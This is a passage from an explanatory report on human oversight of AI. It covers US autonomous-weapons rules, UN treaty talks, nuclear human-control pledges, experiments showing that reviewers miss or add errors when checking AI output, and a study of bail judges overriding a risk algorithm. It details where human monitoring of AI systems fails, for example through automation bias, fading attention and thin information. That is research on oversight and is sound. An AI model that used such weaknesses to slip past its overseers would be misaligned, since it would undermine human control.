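| South Korea's AI Basic Act (since 22 January 2026) | People whom the business assigns | During use, with no review of each case | Not specified | To manage and supervise the system | A corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |

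## What do rules on weapons and nuclear forces require?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires the department to design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US military policy does not require anyone to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. The current version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from November 2012.

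### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target once somebody has activated the weapon.

| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | A homing missile fired at a chosen tank | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Not required for certain defensive uses against equipment |
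| Other autonomous | The weapon, with no further human action | A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks them | Required, with an exception for some non-lethal weapons |

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first category roughly to a human in the loop and the second to a human on the loop. The match is loose because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must choose the target but does not have to control the weapon when it hits. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that its sensor will detect only the targets they selected.

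A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security tests this distinction with the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If they may, software decides which tanks belonged to the group, which comes close to selecting the targets.

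Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how a military uses it. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each strike. A weapon can therefore be semi-autonomous only because of the procedure for using it. The directive partly guards against misuse of such weapons by requiring approval for the autonomous mode of a weapon that has both modes, and by barring commanders from using a weapon in a way that would require a review it has not passed.

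### Judgement before launch

People can exercise judgement long before a strike, when they choose the kind of target, the area and the period. Suppose a commander considers the risk to civilians in a 20-kilometre square, then sends a drone to attack enemy radars there over the next two hours. The drone finds the radars and attacks them without asking anyone. This could satisfy the directive, provided that the drone keeps to the area and time the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further instructions.

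The US delegation told the UN in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship at sea needs different supervision from a drone over a town. But the vagueness also gives the department a lot of room to decide that it has met its own standard.

Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, and the revised text does not contain it either. The official may have been describing how US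 forces operate today, which they could change without changing the directive.

### Two reviews and a waiver

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the undersecretary for research in the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second.

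They check that operators can exercise appropriate judgement, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they also check that tests were realistic and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

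Supervised weapons are exempt from review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against equipment such as missiles. A gun defending a base would still need review if it selected people as targets by itself. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has helped to run armed drone operations.

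Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The directive does not ban any weapon, as a Pentagon official confirmed to Breaking Defense (2023) when the revision came out.

### The update ordered in 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued in June, required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed by the end of September, but as of early December the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one to rely on.

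The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop could provide. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire and doubted that 90 days was enough time for analysis (Gallego (2026)).

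The department is meanwhile planning to use many more autonomous weapons. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). But its AI oversight office is short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The directive requires the AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible AI plan, but 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April.

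The GAO also surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that any autonomous weapon escaped review.

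### Thirteen seconds on a ship

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. If its radar picks up a missile 5.5 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, and the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, the supervisor has about 13 seconds before the gun fires. If the gun does not fire, the missile hits the ship five seconds later.

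In that time, a supervisor who already knows that a friendly aircraft is due from that direction can press the button to hold fire, but there is no time to radio the aircraft or check with the bridge. The supervisor can also stop the gun after it starts firing, but at 4,500 rounds a minute, it fires another 75 rounds for each second they hesitate. If they are wrong to stop it, the crew could be killed.

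The supervisor can do far more beforehand by switching the gun to automatic only when an attack is likely, blocking it from firing in certain directions and warning pilots to stay clear. The directive requires operators of a supervised weapon to be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time for them to do so.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

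On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had a longer intervention window, with about a minute to decide whether to fire.

Britain's board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The jet also did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to a headquarters that might have recognised the aircraft.

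The board noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. A 2005 review of the system's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the enemy fired few missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns were about one per 20,000 sorties, so a system that almost never made this mistake could still kill its own side's pilots. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

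A person decided to fire, but had little to go on except the Patriot system's wrong classification. More human control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators had also had another source of information.

### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that suggests targets to an officer, who then orders an ordinary air strike, may therefore not need the directive's senior review, even if the officer accepts every suggestion.

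US doctrine on choosing targets is moving towards more automation, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished revision of the doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision describes current practice as human-in-the-loop and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

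The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Both accounts can be true, because the reply concerns the present and does not rule out the future change anticipated in the doctrine passages that Bloomberg reported.

Journalists and the military disagree more directly about how Israel has used AI in the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army's own checks had reportedly found errors in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database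 for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Records of what analysts opened before approving each target could help settle the dispute, but the army has not published them.

### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. This term has no agreed definition either, as Just Security notes, but it implies a minimum level of control that every weapon must meet, whereas the "appropriate" level of judgement in the American standard can be very low in some situations. A treaty would also bind states, while the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive.

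Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. It would restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly.

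A treaty of this kind would probably allow the commander's drone, since it attacks radars, but with limits, for example on where and for how long it may search. It would ban the same drone if it searched for soldiers, however carefully the commander had chosen the area. Under the US directive, a drone that searches for soldiers could still be fielded if it passed the reviews.

One objection to a treaty is that rivals may not comply. Some US defence leaders have argued that the country might have to develop such weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an inspector could not tell from looking at a drone like the Altius whether its operators approve each strike.

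### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its existing protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

The convention's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

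About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal treaty negotiations. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

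The experts had made some progress before the conference, agreeing on elements of a possible instrument, though not on its legal status. Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty made that way could set a standard for the countries that join, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

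### Nuclear weapons

After US President Biden and Chinese President Xi met in Peru in November 2024, the White House stated that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The statement is not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance.

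It also covers only the decision itself. If AI wrongly reported an incoming attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still decide whether to launch. But like the Patriot crew, the president might have no independent way to check the warning in time.

The US defence authorisation act passed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter 2023 bill, which would have barred federal funding for nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, did not pass. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills on human responsibility and skills in military AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

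Executive policy went further under President Biden. A framework accompanying his October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The rule therefore covered warnings as well as launches. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which probably includes the framework. A classified annex to the new memorandum may contain a replacement.

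Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", a statement that does not mention military decisions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

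Bessent also described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. A rule for every military decision could forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically, but a rule for major operations probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count or how anyone would monitor compliance. At a summit in September, the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Either side could perhaps use it to raise a suspected breach, but without a written text they might first have to argue about what they had agreed.

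## Do people catch an AI system's errors in experiments?

In most experiments, people who check an AI system's work catch some of its errors, miss others and change some correct outputs to incorrect ones. Checking improves accuracy only when people fix more errors than they add.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the system's error rate. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that overriding a wrong output corrects it and that overriding a correct output creates an error. The error rate after review is then

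(1 − H) × e + F × (1 − e)

where the first term covers the errors the reviewer misses and the second covers those the reviewer adds. The total is lower than e only if

H × e > F × (1 − e)

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. This fixes 35 errors and leaves 15, but it also makes 95 of the 950 correct outputs wrong. The total is 110 errors, compared with 50 without review. If the reviewer still caught 70% of the errors, review would reduce the total only if they overrode fewer than about 3.7% of the correct outputs.

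The more accurate the system is, the harder it becomes to improve by review.

| System's error rate | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Break-even false-override rate, if the hit rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.7% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs could improve a system that errs 10% of the time but, with the same skill, worsen one that errs 5% of the time, because the second system has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override.

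In other words, a reviewer reduces errors only if more than half of their overrides are right. In the example, only 35 of the reviewer's 130 overrides (27%) were right. An office could therefore recheck a sample of overrides to learn whether its reviewers reduce errors, even if it did not know the software's error rate.

Reviewers can lower their false-override rate by objecting only when they are very sure, but they then catch fewer errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. The theory distinguishes between how well someone can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily they object. Under its standard bell-curve model, the reviewer in the example could cut the false-override rate from 10% to 1%, but the hit rate would fall from 70% to about 30%, leaving about 45 errors. Even with the best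 possible threshold for objecting, this reviewer could only reduce the total from 50 to about 44.

The condition treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are refusals of a benefit, and wrongly refusing someone does five times as much harm as wrongly paying someone. If a wrongful payment does one unit of harm, the 50 wrongful refusals do 250 units without review. The first reviewer leaves 15 wrongful refusals and adds 95 wrongful payments, for a total of 170 units. Review would then be worth having even though it more than doubled the number of errors.

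### People with AI, compared with either alone

Few experiments report hit rates and false-override rates. Many more compare how well people do alone, the AI does alone, and people do with the AI's help. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like a human in the loop.

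People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about the performance measured in these experiments would on average have done better to use just the better performer, whether that was the person or the AI.

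The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. This is a problem for the kind of oversight that worried Bainbridge, in which people check a machine that does the job better than they do.

One experiment in the sample gave people from the same pool several tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, which is close to chance, and 69% with the AI, four points worse than the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task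 are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

An AI that is wrong 27% of the time should be fairly easy to improve. People who corrected 70% of its errors could wrongly override up to 26% of its correct answers without lowering overall accuracy. In the experiments, people often made such systems worse, which suggests that they would struggle even more with more accurate ones. However, some of the experiments used online workers with little at stake, and the effects varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

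Most of these experiments also predate the current generation of language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new meta-analysis that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the results, and the analysis updates as new studies appear. The October version drew on 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

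Only 171 of the 1,955 results in this analysis include the AI's performance on its own, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. The researchers also checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage. But the two meta-analyses share almost no studies and show the same pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to older AI.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some medical researchers plant errors in an AI's advice to see how doctors respond. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an early experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

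The table uses these results to estimate roughly whether the readers would have improved on the software. It counts every rating that differed from a correct suggestion as a false override, and assumes that 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Wrong when the suggestion was right | Errors per 100 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
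| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29 |
| Software alone | | | 30 |

Only the very experienced readers would have made fewer errors than the software, about one fewer per 100 mammograms. If the software had been wrong 5% of the time and these readers had behaved in the same way, they would have made almost 20 errors per 100 mammograms, compared with the software's 5. The rating scale exaggerates the harm, since a reader who chooses the category next to the correct one may not harm the patient. The software was also imaginary, so the experiment measured how radiologists react to what they think is AI advice.

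Doctors also follow wrong advice from real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations too, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

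The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If that group did as well on those cases as the other group, it scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors.

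ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial was small, and half of the cases contained an error, which is more than doctors would tolerate for long in a real tool. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned doctors to diagnose cases with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 participants was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.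 Either the doctors didn't ask it the right things or they didn't believe its answers, and in both cases a reviewer would have thrown away correct outputs.

### Whether overseers correct or add discrimination

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human oversight is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. To see whether it does, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

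The researchers first had members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay, so they knew how well each "applicant" performed. The professionals then chose 12 times between two applicants to hire or lend to, and earned more if their choice performed well. Some decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

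Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The AI still changed who got chosen. Without it, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

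Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because the professionals tended to override both systems, partly to suit their own preferences. Their distrust still did not protect women from the biased AI. A system that shifts thousands of choices slightly in one direction can cause discrimination even when people reject its advice almost half the time. The overrides also did not improve performance, since most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

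Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and some participants questioned how the experiment described and graded applicants. But unlike real employers, the researchers knew how the rejected applicants would have performed.

An American experiment found that people follow biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Participants had four minutes per round to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similarly good CVs, and the fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

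With no AI, or with simulated AI that had no racial preference, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group's candidates, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought they were low-quality or unimportant.

Participants had little chance of noticing a mild bias. When four candidates are equally good, recommending two white men is defensible in any single round, and each participant saw only two rounds with a biased AI. This kind of discrimination shows up across many decisions, so even a careful recruiter may miss it when reviewing one shortlist. But participants' choices still closely followed the AI in the most extreme version, where it recommended every white candidate and nobody else for high-status jobs, or the reverse. The CVs were fictitious and no real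 job was at stake, which may have made participants less inclined to disagree with the AI's recommendations.

### Three causes of missed errors

Reviewers may miss an error because they trust the system too much, lack the information to judge its output, or stop paying close attention when errors are rare.

Excessive trust is easiest to see in tasks that people can do well without help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to classify images of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI made a systematic error, such as calling healthy samples diseased. Participants could see the cells for themselves, yet in the third experiment those with AI support made more errors than those who worked alone. Some participants in these experiments later repeated the AI's bias when they classified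 samples without it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. People with a favourable attitude to AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions, which fits the explanation that people miss errors because they trust AI. Participants also corrected fewer when a correction took extra effort. This second effect is a matter of motivation, so it may also occur in people who are sceptical of AI.

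Lack of information is a different problem, because more suspicion doesn't help someone who can't tell which answers to suspect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions outside their expertise. The participants could question a version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which was right about 75% of the time. They knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

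In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. So giving reviewers time and a search engine may not be enough to catch errors. Someone who already expects the answer to be right may look for pages that agree with it.

Programmers can run into the same problem in their own field. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a set of checks, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and were highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks, such as seeing whether the program worked at all, some never produced evidence that could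 have revealed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. The study is small, but it recorded where people looked and what they clicked, so it could distinguish activity from useful checking.

People check a system's output less carefully when it is usually right. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images while a mock AI drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly found. When the boxes were more accurate, people did better and faster overall, but they were also more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped looking carefully at what was inside. People who noticed that the system was performing badly searched the images thoroughly.

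Regular users of AI describe a similar change in themselves. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment. One had stopped checking the AI's work after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Checking less is sensible for unimportant tasks, since checking takes time and rarely finds anything, but it is the wrong habit for someone whose job is to catch the rare errors.

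Falling attention makes the break-even condition harder to meet. Suppose a system's error rate drops from 5% to 1%, and the reviewer's hit rate drops from 70% to 40% as a result. The highest tolerable rate of false overrides then falls from 3.7% to 0.4%, so the reviewer could wrongly override only about 4 of the 990 correct outputs in every 1,000.

### What explanations, training and warnings did

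In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining an AI's output nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its output. However, they measured those gains against people working alone, and people can gain more by following good advice more often without getting better at rejecting bad advice. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

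Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong AI advice and others in which explanations helped. In the Italian and German experiment, the professionals saw how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade, including the plus signs for being male, but the generic AI still shifted their choices against women.

Training has had mixed results too. The doctors in Pakistan still followed planted errors after twenty hours of training, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell whether they would have followed more without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they are trained in AI. Both findings could be true if training mainly teaches people to make better use of sound advice.

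In the CV experiment, participants who took an implicit association test before screening CVs were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status.

Warnings worked better, but only partly. When Vicente and Matute told students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, they followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than students told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But warned participants still made more errors than people who had no AI. Doctors and other clinicians reading chest X-rays also followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial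 Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

A general warning doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. If reviewers respond by objecting more often to everything, they catch more errors but also override more correct outputs, which may cancel out the gain when the system is accurate. A warning about a particular case is more useful, as long as it is usually right.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of such warnings with 72 doctors trained in AI. They assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings from the judgements of three other language models. The doctors who saw this information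 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. If several models make the same mistake, perhaps because they were trained on similar texts, the light may be green when it should warn the doctor.

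### Where people helped

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a recent randomised trial in which general cardiologists oversaw the work of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (details the model had made up). They identified most of these hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they had AMIE's help.

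The trial did not test AMIE without supervision, so it can't show that review met the break-even condition. If the cardiologists caught 80% of the hallucinations, they could have wrongly changed up to 5.6% of the sound responses before doing more harm than good. A specialist can check many of the hallucinations, such as a heart scan finding that did not appear in the patient's report, but errors of reasoning may be harder to find.

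Experts working on familiar tasks generally resist wrong advice better than online workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that suited them, while five of the nine that did hired online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Experiments with online workers may therefore overstate automation bias among professionals. But the mammogram readers were professionals doing a familiar task, and most of them accepted wrong suggestions.

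Dividing the work also seems to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. For instance, an official might judge whether a couple really live together while the software calculates the payment, and neither would have to check the other's work. This analysis was exploratory, and the 2024 one had found only three experiments that divided the work this way, too few to show a reliable effect.

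People are most useful as checkers when they have knowledge that the system lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people questioning a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer correctly. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy would outperform either alone without anyone detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning. The advantage shrinks as models gain more of the knowledge their overseers have.

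## How does oversight work in real offices, courts and hospitals?

Reviewers in some workplaces reject more than half of an algorithm's recommendations of a particular kind, while reviewers in others accept results they distrust. Neither practice reliably improves decisions. As in the experiments, people do best when they know something the system doesn't, but at work they also need the time and freedom to use that knowledge.

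### Bail judges

In one large mid-Atlantic American city, judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. An algorithm recommends release or detention after scoring details such as the defendant's age and criminal record, and judges may override it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

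Judges spent little time on each case. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video link, and the prosecutor almost never attended.

It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which gave the judges similar mixes of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how often such defendants miss a court date or are arrested again. The researchers could then estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They held the share constant because a strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one even without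 being better at identifying risky defendants.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen defendants at random. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial.

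These estimates depend on how well the lenient judges' cases represent other judges' cases. Without this extrapolation, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The study also measures only missed court dates and new arrests. That is reasonable here because the law limits these judges to considering those outcomes, but it would be less fair to judges with broader aims.

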